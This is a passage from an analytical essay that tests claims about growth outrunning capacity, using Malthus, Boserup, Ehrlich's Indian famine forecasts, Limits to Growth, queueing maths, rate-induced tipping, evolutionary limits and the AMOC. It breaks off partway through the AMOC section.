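In 1960 the population was growing because deaths were falling while births stayed high. Deaths could keep falling only while there were still early deaths that medicine and sanitation could prevent. The world then had about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people. If that rate had held while deaths fell to 8 per 1,000, roughly today's level, growth would have peaked at 2.7% a year. The formula's growth rate exceeds 2.7% from 1990 onwards. Even with 50 births per 1,000, as in the most fertile countries of the time, growth would have fallen behind the formula's by 2003. This arithmetic could have been done by hand in 1960, and it gives a far more useful deadline than one based on the length of a pregnancy.

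The next step is to compare that date with the date of the limit. Suppose "squeezed" means 1,000 people on every square mile of land, about as crowded as the Netherlands was in 1970. That would take 53 billion people, which the formula reaches in 2023. So the formula's growth had to stop at least twenty years before it reached the limit. But slower growth could still have reached the limit, since a steady 2.7% a year from 1990 would have produced 53 billion people by about 2077.

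Whether that happened depended on the other driver, high birth rates, which persisted because parents wanted large families. No one in 1960 could have calculated when that would change, but birth rates had already fallen in much of Europe, which suggested that it might. The UN now expects a world population of about 10 billion in 2077.

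## Check whether capacity grows in response

Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that technology would keep feeding a growing population. Malthus had denied this, arguing that the capacity to produce food could not keep up with population growth.

Malthus started from two postulates, that people need food and that the passion between the sexes will stay much as it is. From these he argued that unchecked population grows geometrically and food only arithmetically. He estimated that an unchecked population doubles every twenty-five years. He assumed that farmers could add, every twenty-five years, as much food as they produced at the start, which he thought generous. If population and food both start at 1, they reach 16 and 5 after a century, and 256 and 9 after two.

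The population never reaches 256 because people can't live without food. Malthus thought two kinds of check held population down. Preventive checks lower births, as when people who doubt that they can support a family put off marrying. Positive checks raise deaths, through hunger, disease and whatever else shortens the lives of the poor. He believed this pressure was always at work, though later writers used his ratios to predict a crash at a particular date.

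Malthus thought that capacity does respond to pressure, but too little to leave anyone better off for long. Suppose a country grows enough food for seven million people and its population rises to eight million. Wages fall, food prices rise, and fewer of the poor marry. But cheap labour also encourages farmers to hire more hands, plough fresh land and manure the old fields, until the food supply again matches the population. Then more of the poor can marry, and the cycle starts again.

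### Tests on the centuries before 1800

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, turned this into a model that data could contradict. Write *y* for income per worker, *L* for the number of workers, *X* for land and *A* for the level of technology:

*y* = (*AX*/*L*)^*α*, with *α* between 0 and 1.

More workers on the same land produce less each. Parents spend a fixed share *γ* of their income *y* on children, and each child costs *ρ*, so an adult raises *n* = *γy*/*ρ* surviving children. The population is steady when *n* is 1, which happens when *y* = *ρ*/*γ*, an income that does not depend on technology. Better farming raises incomes for a while, but the extra income supports more children, and output per worker falls as the population grows until income is back where it was. Population ends up proportional to the level of technology, *A*.

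Before industrialisation, technically advanced societies should therefore have been more crowded than others but no richer. Ashraf and Galor compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. A large population might cause technical progress, so they needed a measure of technology that did not depend on population in those years. They used the time since each region took up farming, which depended partly on how many wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication lived there. Regions with better land or an earlier start to farming had much denser populations. The effects on income were about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

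Estimates of income in the year 1000 are few and rough, so the finding of no effect on income is weaker evidence than the finding of an effect on density. But Ashraf and Galor also cite studies of England and Sweden in which higher incomes raised births and lowered deaths, as the model requires.

This evidence supports Malthus's claim that population growth absorbs gains in food, but it gives little support to his claim that food supply grows only arithmetically while population grows geometrically. World population roughly quadrupled between the year 1 and 1800, so the food supply must have grown about as much. That is less than 0.1% a year, slow enough for extra births to absorb the whole gain.

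Since then, income per head has risen tenfold. Railways and steamships let Europeans buy food from new farmland, fertiliser raised yields, and productivity grew faster than population. Higher incomes also stopped leading parents to have more children. In the model, a tenfold rise in income leads to ten surviving children per adult, but most rich countries today have fewer than one.

### Pressure as a cause of capacity

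In 1965 the Danish economist Ester Boserup reversed Malthus's order of causes. In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth*, she argued that farmers often know how to get more food from their land but don't do it because it takes more work. Where land is plentiful, a family may clear a patch of forest, crop it for two years and leave it fallow for twenty. As the population grows, the fallow period shortens and then disappears, and eventually the same field carries two crops a year, twenty-two times as many harvests as before. Each step takes more weeding, manuring or irrigation per sack of grain, so people take it only when they have too many mouths to feed without it.

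Ashraf and Galor describe a 1993 test of this idea by the economist Michael Kremer. If more people bring faster progress, and progress supports more people, the growth rate of world population should rise in proportion to population size. Kremer found that it did through most of history. This is the same hyperbolic growth that von Foerster fitted, so Kremer's pattern ended when von Foerster's did.

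Boserup and Malthus can both be right. Ashraf and Galor point out that incomes stay flat even in a model where population drives invention. Boserup's farmers may work longer hours than their grandparents and eat no better. Boserup and Malthus disagree largely about speed. If people expand capacity only as fast as hunger forces them to, they remain close to the limit, and one failed harvest can push them over it.

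Julian Simon argued that high metal prices lead people to find new supplies and substitutes, extending Boserup's argument from farmland to all resources. Boserup's argument requires only that people work harder at things they already know, while Simon's requires inventions. It also requires customers who can pay for them, because a starving family with no money does not raise the price of wheat.

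### *The Population Bomb*

Ehrlich (1968) wrote in *The Population Bomb* that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over." The revised edition of 1971 predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and 1980s despite any crash programme. It said that at least ten million people, most of them children, would die in each year of the 1970s, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Ehrlich expected the famines in the "underdeveloped countries", which for him included most of Latin America, Africa and Asia. He was especially pessimistic about India, and could not see how it could feed two hundred million more people by 1980.

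Ehrlich had real, recent evidence. Food production per person in poor countries had stayed level until about 1958 and then slipped. Bad harvests in 1965 and 1966 wiped out a decade of gains, and in 1966 the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Ehrlich also knew about the new varieties of wheat and rice, but thought they could gain "a decade or two" at best.

By 1981 India had roughly 170 million more people than when the book came out. The table lists the country's official harvest figures, which include pulses as well as grain, alongside its census counts.

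| Harvest | Grain (million tonnes) | Population (millions) | Kilograms per person (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 82 | 439 | 190 |
| 1970–71 | 108 | 548 | 200 |
| 1980–81 | 130 | 683 | 190 |
| 1990–91 | 176 | 846 | 210 |
| 2000–01 | 197 | 1,029 | 190 |
| 2010–11 | 244 | 1,211 | 200 |

In the drought year of 1965–66, the harvest was only 72 million tonnes, or about 150 kilograms per person. Ehrlich visited Delhi in 1966. Over the fifty years in the table, output and population both nearly tripled. Capacity only just kept pace, and many Indians continued to eat poorly. But India stopped depending on American wheat, and the economics site Econlib dates the country's self-sufficiency in grain to 1974.

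Famine deaths fell in the same period. Famines commonly killed more than ten million people a decade through the 1960s and have killed one to two million a decade since, according to the Our World in Data figures in Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*. The historian Cormac Ó Gráda, cited by Econlib, lists six famines that each killed more than a million people in the fifty years before Ehrlich's 1968 book. The worst on his list after 1968, in North Korea in the 1990s, killed between 600,000 and a million.

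These counts don't quite measure what Ehrlich predicted. He noted that starving people usually die of disease as they weaken, and he cited an estimate that ten to twenty million people were already dying of hunger every year. The famine series omits most of these deaths because it includes only famines that killed at least 100,000 people (Our World in Data, *Deaths from famines by region and decade*). The world's overall death rate is a fairer test because it includes all deaths. It fell from about 12 per 1,000 people in 1970 to about 9 in 1990.

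The famine counts also don't measure farming very well. Ó Gráda names war or government policy as a cause of five of the six great famines on Econlib's list. Our World in Data's *Why do far fewer people die in famines today* describes food supply per person as an overrated explanation for the decline in famine deaths, and includes better health among several others. The harvest table is more direct evidence that capacity grew.

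### Twenty-five years of wheat

Nitrogen fertiliser raises wheat yields, but traditional wheat is tall, and when heavily fertilised it grows top-heavy and falls over before harvest. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, crossed local wheats with descendants of a short-stemmed Japanese variety. The dwarf plants stayed upright under heavy doses of fertiliser and put more of their growth into grain and less into straw. To save time, Borlaug bred two generations a year, moving between a lowland site in the north-west and a highland one near Mexico City. Plants that did well at both sites were insensitive to day length, so they could also grow in India. Breeders in the Philippines produced short-stemmed rice that worked in a similar way.

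The seeds needed water and fertiliser, and farmers needed a reason to pay for both. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India*, an opinion piece from a think tank that favours technological solutions, lists what the Indian state supplied: research through agricultural universities, guaranteed minimum prices, subsidised inputs, credit, and a public corporation that bought grain and held reserves. Farmers learned to grow three times as much wheat and twice as much rice on the same land.

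All of this took years. The Mexican programme began in 1943, and Borlaug joined it the next year. Mexico was growing enough wheat for itself by 1956. Indian scientists started testing the dwarf wheats in 1963, and in 1966 India imported 18,000 tonnes of seed. *The Population Bomb* came out in May 1968, the same spring that India harvested 16.5 million tonnes of wheat, about a third above its previous record.

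The expansion therefore took about a quarter of a century, and most of that time had passed before the warning appeared. Anyone who judged India's capacity by the harvests of 1965 and 1966 would have missed the expansion, because the evidence for it was still in trial plots. Ehrlich's fear would have been reasonable without that head start. If breeders had begun only in 1966 and taken equally long, the seeds would have reached Indian farmers around 1990, when the country had about 350 million more people than in 1966.

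The book's prediction counts as *failed* rather than *averted*, because the work that kept India fed had begun twenty-five years earlier. *Averted* better describes older worries about hunger, since they helped persuade foundations to pay for the research.

The book may have influenced efforts to limit population growth more than efforts to raise capacity. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, says that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. According to the Breakthrough Institute, Indian officials with quotas to fill in 1976 withheld food rations and housing permits from men who refused sterilisation, and surgeons carried out more than six million sterilisations that year. India had run a family planning programme since 1952, so the book's share of the blame is hard to measure. Still, a government that believes capacity can't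 grow will see reducing the pressure as its only option.

### What the higher yields used up

Borlaug did not think he had refuted Ehrlich. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, he called the Green Revolution a temporary success that had given humanity "a breathing space" of about three decades, and Kovarik notes that Borlaug also considered population control essential. Those three decades ended in 2000, and food supplies held up because breeders and farmers kept raising yields and because birth rates fell, as Borlaug had urged.

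A harder objection is that some of the extra grain depends on resources farmers can't replace. In Punjab, one of the states where the new wheat did best, India's Central Ground Water Board finds that people pump out more than one and a half times the water that returns to the ground each year. At least a third of that pumping depletes stored groundwater, so the grain that depends on it doesn't belong in any estimate of lasting capacity. Farmers there get free electricity for their pumps, so they don't see rising bills that would alert them to the depletion.

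Fertiliser factories take nitrogen from the air, which will not run out, but they mostly use natural gas to do it. Soil microbes turn some of the nitrogen that crops don't take up into nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas, and a hotter climate lowers wheat yields. However, the alternative to tripling the yield was to plough much more land, and clearing forest also releases carbon. To estimate fertiliser's climate damage fairly, we have to subtract the damage that clearing would have done.

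Ehrlich took the environmental costs as vindication and said in 2009 that his book had been "way too optimistic". But a groundwater shortage in the 2040s would not make his prediction of famines in the 1970s correct. His objection is a new outpacing claim, about water or climate, and it needs its own rate, capacity and date. It looks stronger than the old one, since the water table in Punjab is already falling.

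### *The Limits to Growth*

Relieving one limit can bring on the next. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows, 1972), part of work for a think tank called the Club of Rome, explored this with a computer model of the world called World3. The model has five connected sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, *Recalibration of limits to growth*, 2023).

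Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. A larger population has more children, and more industrial capital allows more investment, which adds to the capital. Famine, pollution and resource depletion slow this growth, but only after a delay. A pollutant may cause harm decades after its release, and a population with many young people keeps growing long after couples start having fewer children. Because of these delays, population and industry overshoot the level that the environment can support, and the overshoot then lowers that level.

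The best-known scenario, the "standard run", assumes no major change in how the system works. As resources run down, industry must spend more of its capital extracting them and has less left to replace machines. Industrial output falls, farms lose the supplies industry made for them, and death rates rise. Resilience, a website on sustainability, dates the decline in output to the mid-2020s and the decline in population to the mid-2030s.

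Adding resources does not prevent collapse in the model. If a stock would last fifty years with use growing by 4% a year, doubling it adds only about sixteen years. In the run with doubled resources, growth lasts longer, and pollution causes the collapse instead. Holding population constant from 1975 doesn't prevent collapse either, because industry keeps growing and exhausts the resources by itself. Meadows and colleagues found a set of policies that leads to a lasting balance if people adopt them in 1975. If people wait until 2000, food and resources run short before 2100. During those twenty-five years of delay, people use about as many resources as they would have used in 125 years had they adopted the policies in 1975.

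Economists objected mainly to the way the model handles capacity. According to Nebel and colleagues, critics thought it underestimated human ingenuity and the incentive that rising prices give people to look for alternatives. In the 1972 runs, better technology arrives on a date the modellers choose, whether or not anything has become scarce. The runs leave out Simon's mechanism and the kind of discovery that made iron reserves grow while miners were using them up. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) adds that some settings were so sensitive that the modellers had to tune them to get the published results. It describes World3 as a model that illustrates ideas, although its makers presented it as something more scientific.

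Graham Turner compared the scenarios with later events in 2008 and again in 2012, and both times found that the standard run fitted best. Gaya Herrington, in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), used a later version of the model and found that two other scenarios fitted best. One was the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse. The other assumed unprecedented technological progress and ends in a moderate decline. She could not tell them apart, because for several variables the scenarios separate clearly only after 2020.

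That difficulty weakens all such comparisons. Until about 2020 the scenarios mostly describe growth, and as with the S-curves earlier, a good fit to growth does not show what comes after it. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Could economic growth substantially slow down in the next* pointed out that the scenarios in one data check were also too pessimistic, since the real world had more food, more industrial output and lower mortality than any of them.

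Nebel and colleagues went further and adjusted the model itself, using a computer to vary 35 of its settings until the results came as close as possible to eight sets of data from the last fifty years. The total error fell by 18%, but the recalibrated model still collapses between 2024 and 2030 because resources run out.

Some of the new settings are odd. The average life of industrial capital rises from 2 years to 15, and the delay before pollution does harm rises from 20 years to more than 110. The share of working-age people in the labour force goes from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. The fit for food, the variable that matters most for famine, gets slightly worse. Nebel and colleagues cite a fall in human development after 2019 and a rise in the death rate in 2020 as signs of a turn, but both came with the pandemic and have since reversed. They warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable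 and that the model holds only for the rising part of the curves, so it is weak evidence that a collapse will begin.

The verdict on the standard run is *open*, though not for much longer, since its decline in population is due in about ten years.

### Wheat and whales

*The Limits to Growth* also describes an industry that expanded the wrong capacity. After 1945, whalers' capacity to catch whales grew every year while the oceans' capacity to supply them shrank. Whalers built bigger and more powerful boats, killed more whales and got less oil. When blue whales became scarce, they hunted fin whales, then sei whales, then sperm whales.

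When someone says that capacity can or can't keep up, comparing the whalers with India's wheat farmers suggests asking first whether there is a substitute for what is running short. India could not enlarge its land, but fertiliser and better seed could stand in for more of it. The whalers had only other whales, although their customers could change to vegetable oil and petroleum. So it also matters whose capacity is in question, because the whaling industry was near its end while people who needed lamp oil or margarine could use products made from other materials.

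The next thing to check is who gains by expanding capacity. Indian farmers gained by growing more because the state guaranteed them a price. Whalers gained by catching whales before their competitors did, and nobody earned anything by leaving whales to breed. Even where expansion is profitable, it may not help the people at risk, because food output can grow without any increase in the number of people who can afford to eat. In Mexico, 3% of farms grew 80% of the additional food, while the average landless labourer's work fell from 194 days a year in 1950 to 100 in 1960. Ehrlich noted that rich countries deliberately grew less in 1969 because they had been unable to sell their surplus grain to hungry people without money.

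An estimate of how long expansion takes should include the years before anyone outside the project has heard of it. A forecaster in 1966 needed to visit the research stations as well as the ports where American wheat was arriving. Someone who expects capacity to grow in time should be able to name a project like Borlaug's that is already under way, because the incentive to start one may come twenty years too late.

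The last thing to check is what the expansion uses up. If it draws down a stock, such as groundwater or whales, dividing the usable stock by the yearly net loss gives roughly how many years it will last. An aquifer with 300 cubic kilometres of usable water that loses 12 a year will last twenty-five years, which is as long as it took to get from the start of the Mexican wheat programme to the Indian harvest of 1968.

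## Check whether speed alone can break the system

Change can do damage by arriving too fast, even if capacity will eventually grow enough. Work can pile up in a queue, a system can fall too far behind a safe state that is moving, or a population can evolve more slowly than its environment changes. The mathematics and the consequences of exceeding the limit differ in each case.

### Queues

A hypothetical office has one clerk, who can decide an average of 100 cases in a 40-hour week, or one every 24 minutes. Cases arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. The share of the clerk's capacity in use, *u*, is 0.9 when 90 new cases arrive each week. In the simplest queueing model, the average number of cases waiting or being decided is *u*/(1 − *u*).

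The formula comes from comparing how often the queue grows with how often it shrinks. Over a long period, the office must go from three cases to four about as often as it goes from four back to three. New cases arrive *u* times as fast as the clerk finishes old ones, so the office spends *u* times as long with four cases as with three. The same ratio holds between any number of cases and the next one up. The share of time with *n* cases is therefore (1 − *u*)*u*^*n*, and the average of *n* is *u*/(1 − *u*).

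| New cases a week | Capacity in use | Average number in the office | Average working time until a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 1 | 48 minutes |
| 80 | 80% | 4 | 2 hours |
| 90 | 90% | 9 | 4 hours |
| 99 | 99% | 99 | 40 hours |

Irregularity causes the waiting. If a case arrived every 24 minutes and each took exactly 24 minutes, nobody would wait even at 100%. But when cases arrive at random, the clerk sometimes has nothing to do and can't save that time for the next busy day. If every case took 24 minutes but arrivals stayed random, the average at 90% would fall from nine to about five.

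Strain therefore appears well before the inflow exceeds capacity, so neither long waits nor a queue that keeps growing proves that it has. At 90% of capacity, the office's queue gets close to its average length within a couple of months. At 99% this takes several years, and the queue tends to grow all that time even though the clerk can handle the cases.

At 110 cases a week, the queue has no stable average length. It grows by about ten cases a week and reaches 520 after a year, when a new case waits a little over five weeks. If arrivals then fall to 90 a week, the clerk clears the backlog in another year. If they stay at 110, adding a second clerk would clear it in under six weeks. The recovery time is the backlog divided by the spare capacity, so an office can be over its limit for a year and still recover completely.

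This assumes that cases lose nothing by waiting and that the clerk works as well with 500 files on the desk as with five. These assumptions don't hold in some systems (in a hospital, for example, patients can get sicker while they wait), but there the harm comes from something besides the queue.

### Falling behind a moving valley

Other systems don't recover when the pressure eases. Ritchie and colleagues picture a ball in a valley next to a hilltop. The ball is the system's present state, the valley is the state it would settle into, and the hilltop is the threshold beyond which it runs away. A change in outside conditions slides the whole landscape sideways. The ball rolls along with the valley if the landscape slides slowly, but if it slides fast enough and far enough, the hilltop passes under the ball, which then rolls down the other side. This happens even though the valley is always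 there, meaning that conditions never reach a level at which the safe state disappears.

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, give an equation that behaves this way:

d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + *λ*)² − *m*.

Here *x* is the state of the system, *λ* is the outside condition, which rises at a steady speed *s*, and *m* is a positive number that sets how strongly the system returns to its valley.

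With *m* = 1 and *λ* fixed, *x* stops changing where (*x* + *λ*)² equals 1, which puts the valley at *x* = −*λ* − 1 and the hilltop at *x* = −*λ* + 1. Between them the right side of the equation is negative, so *x* falls back into the valley. Above the hilltop it is positive, and *x* runs away. When *λ* rises at speed *s*, the valley and the hilltop both move down at that speed, and *x* has to follow. But *x* can't fall faster than 1 unit per unit of time, the speed it reaches halfway between the valley and the hilltop, so the critical rate is 1, or *m* in general.

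To check this, write *y* for *x* + *λ*, the system's position relative to the landscape. The valley is then always at −1 and the hilltop at +1, and the equation becomes

d*y*/d*t* = *y*² − 1 + *s*.

With *s* = 0.75, the right side is zero at *y* = −0.5. A system that starts in the valley falls half a unit behind and stays there, however far *λ* rises. With *s* = 1.25, the right side is *y*² + 0.25, which is always positive, so the system keeps falling further behind. It passes the hilltop after about 4.4 units of time, when *λ* has risen by 5.5. In the slower run, *λ* takes 7.4 units of time to rise by the same amount, and the system never reaches the hilltop.

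The amount of change still matters. If *λ* stops after rising by 5 at the faster speed, the system is still on the valley's side of the hilltop and rolls back. If *λ* rises by less than 2 in total, even a sudden jump is harmless, because the new hilltop doesn't get past the old valley. Ritchie and colleagues recommend comparing the new hilltop with the old valley to test whether a system is vulnerable at all. Anyone who claims that a critical rate exists therefore has to show that the total change is large enough for speed to matter.

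Ashwin and colleagues also show that the critical rate is lower when a system starts closer to the hilltop. If an earlier disturbance has pushed *y* up to 0.5, any speed above 0.75 tips the system. A disturbance can therefore make a previously safe pace dangerous.

They also give a simpler rule for a system that closes a fixed share of the gap each year and fails when the gap reaches a certain size. The fastest steady change it can follow is that share multiplied by the size of the gap at which it fails. If it closes 10% of the gap a year and fails at a gap of 5 units, it can follow a change of up to half a unit a year.

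Ritchie and colleagues describe a model of plants and grazing animals in which slow environmental change leaves slightly more grazers than before, while fast change to the same conditions wipes them out. They find similar behaviour in models of an Atlantic ocean current and an electricity grid. Their real-world example is a near-blackout in England after the 1990 World Cup semi-final. The controllers had prepared for high demand after the match, but not for extra time and penalties, and when the match ended, demand rose too quickly for them to react. Ritchie and colleagues think the speed of the rise mattered more than its peak. They say this is only arguably a case of rate-induced tipping, and the grid stayed up, so the example is weak evidence for the theory.

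### Overshooting and turning back

Time also matters when the danger is a level threshold, because a system can pass a critical level and survive if conditions return before it has moved too far. If *λ* stays at zero in the equation and *m* drops suddenly from 1 to −0.25, the valley and hilltop merge and vanish, and d*x*/d*t* becomes *x*² + 0.25, the same expression as in the fast run. The system again takes about 4.4 units of time to reach the place where the hilltop will be once *m* returns to 1, so it can survive an overshoot lasting 4 units but not one lasting 5. The time available in practice depends on how quickly the system moves. An ice sheet may survive years past its threshold, but a power grid may survive only moments.

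Reversing a dangerous change as fast as possible can itself tip the system, because the reversal also moves the landscape. Suppose *λ* has fallen slowly from 6 to 0, which is harmless in this equation because the system lags on the side away from the hilltop. People then learn that a critical level lies just below 0 and push *λ* back up to 6. The system follows at a speed of 0.75, but at 1.25 it tips when *λ* reaches about 5.5, although it was safe at all these levels on the way down.

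Ritchie and colleagues call this return tipping. In their model, a small overshoot of a critical level can have as many as three critical rates. A very slow overshoot tips the system by keeping it above the level too long. A somewhat faster one is safe, a still faster one tips the system on the way back, and the fastest is safe because it ends before the system can respond. In the model of the electricity grid, however, the faster the reversal of demand, the better the result. A slow reversal ended in a blackout, a medium one in a temporary voltage drop, and a fast one in no noticeable disruption.

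The line between safe and unsafe speeds can even be a fractal, with safe and unsafe speeds mixed together at ever finer scales. Wang, Zheng and Altmann (2026) describe such systems in *Fractals in rate-induced tipping*. In these systems, a speed slightly slower than a safe one may still be unsafe. All these results come from small, idealised models, which can show that a kind of failure is possible but not how common it is.

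### How fast can a population evolve?

Biologists have estimated a critical rate of environmental change, beyond which a population can't keep up. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande worked it out in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch developed the theory in 1995.

Some birds must lay their eggs earlier as springs get warmer and caterpillars appear sooner. Birds that lay early raise more young, so the average laying date gets earlier, but it lags behind the best date. A bigger lag makes selection stronger and evolution faster, so the lag grows until the average date moves as fast as the best date. The population survives if it can still replace itself with that lag.

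Write *L* for the lag and *G* for the genetic variance, roughly the part of the variation between individuals that offspring inherit. Write *γ* for the strength of selection, which measures how steeply survival and reproduction fall away from the best date. In each generation the average moves by *GγL*. If the best date moves by *k* per generation, the lag settles where *GγL* = *k*, at *L* = *k*/(*Gγ*). A lag of that size lowers the population's growth rate by *γL*²/2. If *r* is the growth rate per generation of a perfectly adapted population, growth stops when *γL*²/2 = *r*, which gives the critical rate

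*k*_c = *G* √(2*rγ*).

Suppose we measure the trait in standard deviations and take *G* = 0.25, *γ* = 0.04 and *r* = 0.5. The critical rate is then 0.05 standard deviations per generation. Doubling the genetic variance doubles the critical rate, but doubling the growth rate raises it by only 41%. The loss in growth rate rises with the square of the speed of environmental change, so at half the critical rate the population loses only a quarter of its growth rate and can still look healthy.

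Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, express the limit in degrees of warming per year:

*η*_c = √(2*rγ*/*T*) × *G*/|*B* − *b*|.

*T* is the length of a generation in years, and *r* is now a yearly rate. *B* is the number of days by which the best laying date moves for each degree of warming. *b* is the number of days by which each bird moves its own date in a warmer spring, with no genetic change at all. Biologists call this flexibility plasticity. (Murray, Wright and Araya-Ajoy (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue from climate change*, halve the limit for laying dates, because only females lay eggs, and they leave out plasticity in their basic version.)

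Plasticity can matter more than evolution. *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity* applied the formula to the laying dates of great tits. According to *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025), the birds could keep up with warming of nearly 0.5°C a year with plasticity, but only 0.028°C a year without it. The world is warming by about 0.02°C a year. Pagel and colleagues distrust the higher figure because it is based on the assumption that plasticity has no drawbacks and would still work in springs far warmer than any the birds have known.

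Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, put the usual limit for genetic change alone at about 0.1 standard deviations per generation. Pagel and colleagues simulated 120,000 populations with characteristics typical of wild species and found a lower limit of 0.02 to 0.04. Only about 5% of the populations kept up indefinitely, and the median time to extinction was 141 generations. In 25 real bird populations that were breeding or migrating earlier, they found a median change of 0.022 standard deviations a year, or 0.04 to 0.09 per generation if a generation lasts two to four years. That is at or above the limit from their simulations, but the limit doesn't apply if the change comes from plasticity.

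Selective breeding has produced much faster change. In one experiment, fruit flies changed by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation for 75 to 90 generations. But experiments like this usually discard 80 to 95% of each generation and then restore the population to its old size, and nobody restores wild bird populations this way. The flies had enough genetic variation to change this fast, so the limit in the wild comes mainly from deaths and failed broods. A shrinking population also loses genetic variation, so it becomes less able to adapt when it needs to adapt more.

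The formula assumes that the best value of the trait moves at a constant speed. *Adaptation in general temporally changing environments* (2020) also considers changing speeds. If the movement keeps slowing down, the harm from lagging behind eventually disappears. If it speeds up indefinitely and the supply of genetic variation is fixed, the harm grows without limit and adaptation eventually fails.

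The classic formula also overestimates the speed of change that asexual organisms can survive. Hall, Forien and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of the fittest*, found that such populations depend on a few of their fittest members. Rapid change eliminates these members, so even fairly large populations collapse at lower speeds than the formula predicts.

### Experiments with microbes

The cleanest way to test whether speed matters is to bring populations to the same harsh conditions at different speeds. *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* did this by increasing the dilution of microbial cultures from 667-fold to 1,739-fold. Some populations consisted only of "cooperators", and others were mixed. Every mixed population survived when the dilution rose in two steps, but only one in six survived when it rose in one jump. The populations of pure cooperators survived both treatments,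 so whether the faster change was fatal depended on the population's makeup.

Jahn, Munck and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes*, exposed the gut bacterium *E. coli* to rising doses of three antibiotics. When they doubled the dose every day, only 4 of 24 populations reached the concentration at which doctors class bacteria as resistant. When they raised it by 50% or 25% a day, all the populations did. The 50% schedule reached that concentration in nine days and the doubling schedule in seven, so two extra days saved most of the populations. But every population on the 50% schedule died out later as the dose kept rising.

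An earlier experiment suggests another reason slow change helps, besides leaving more bacteria alive. The University of Washington's *mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013) reports mutations that protected bacteria only at low doses but made possible other mutations that worked at high doses. Bacteria exposed to the high dose from the start gained nothing from the early mutations, so they couldn't develop resistance in these two steps.

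This shows that living populations can die out from a change they could have survived if it had come more slowly. It doesn't confirm the figure of 0.02 to 0.04, which concerns traits that depend on many genes, whereas Jahn and colleagues found only about two mutations in each resistant strain.

### Which mechanism does a claim rely on?

To find out which mechanism a claim depends on, it helps to ask what would happen if the change stopped tomorrow.

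| Mechanism | What to measure | If the change stops |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Arrivals, capacity and backlog | The backlog clears as fast as spare capacity allows |
| Moving valley | How quickly the system recovers from small disturbances, and how far behind it can fall | The system recovers only if it has not passed the hilltop |
| Evolution | Inherited variation, growth rate and generation time | Survivors can adapt and multiply, if enough remain |

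If the answer is that things would stay as bad as they are, the claim is probably about a level threshold or a steady harm rather than speed.

Toffler's worker at the conveyor belt fits none of these rows. Missed blocks pass by without forming a backlog, and the worker can presumably start again when the belt slows down. The experiment shows a limit on speed, but exceeding it causes missed blocks and frustration, with no lasting change of state.

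Gabe and Shimi's argument about institutions is closest to the moving valley, since each technology changes which rules society needs and institutions follow with a delay. Suppose institutions close a tenth of the remaining gap every year. If the rules society needs shift by one unit a year, the gap settles at ten units. If they shift by two, it settles at twenty. Institutions would then stay twice as far behind, which could be very harmful without causing a collapse. A collapse also requires a distance at which institutions stop catching up, and a reason why they stop. If change kept accelerating, the gap would eventually exceed any such distance, but the date would depend on how large that distance is.

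Most claims about society don't go into this much detail, partly because "we can't keep up" fits a queue, a tipping point and a dying species equally well. The measurements are also hard to get. An engineer can disturb a grid slightly and time its recovery, but nobody can give a country a series of small, identical shocks. A society also contains many systems that adjust at different speeds. A stock exchange can reopen within minutes, while a new school curriculum takes years. And unlike a ball in a valley, people can change the landscape by banning a product, delaying its release or compensating the people it harms. A whole society is therefore unlikely to have a fixed critical rate, though a particular bank, court or power grid may well have one.

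## Check whether the threshold can be located and dated

A bank or a power grid may have a threshold that nobody can find before the system crosses it. Climate scientists and ecologists, who have looked for thresholds more closely than anyone else, have found it much easier to show that one exists than to say where it lies or when a system will cross it.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

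The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. Warming and meltwater make the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. The circulation then brings less salt north, which makes the water there lighter still. This feedback could shut the circulation down, which would make parts of Europe much colder.

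The current estimate puts the threshold at 4°C of global warming, with a range from 1.4 to 8°C. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) tests whether any single temperature can be right. It reports runs of a detailed climate model, the Community Earth System Model, in which carbon dioxide rose from 285 parts per million (ppm) to about four times that level at three different speeds. The real concentration is now rising by about 2.6 ppm a year.

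| Rise in CO₂ per year | Length of run | What the circulation did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm | 1,750 years | Stayed strong up to 5.5°C of warming |
| 2.5 ppm | 350 years | Began to collapse at 2.02°C |
| 5 ppm | 175 years | Began to collapse at 1.99°C |

In the slow run, the deep water has time to get lighter along with the surface water, so the surface water can still sink. More water also evaporates from the warmer Atlantic, which leaves it saltier, and there is less sea ice to melt into it. In the fast runs, the circulation can't keep up with the change, like the ball in the moving valley. The surface gets lighter much sooner than the deep water, and the sinking stops.

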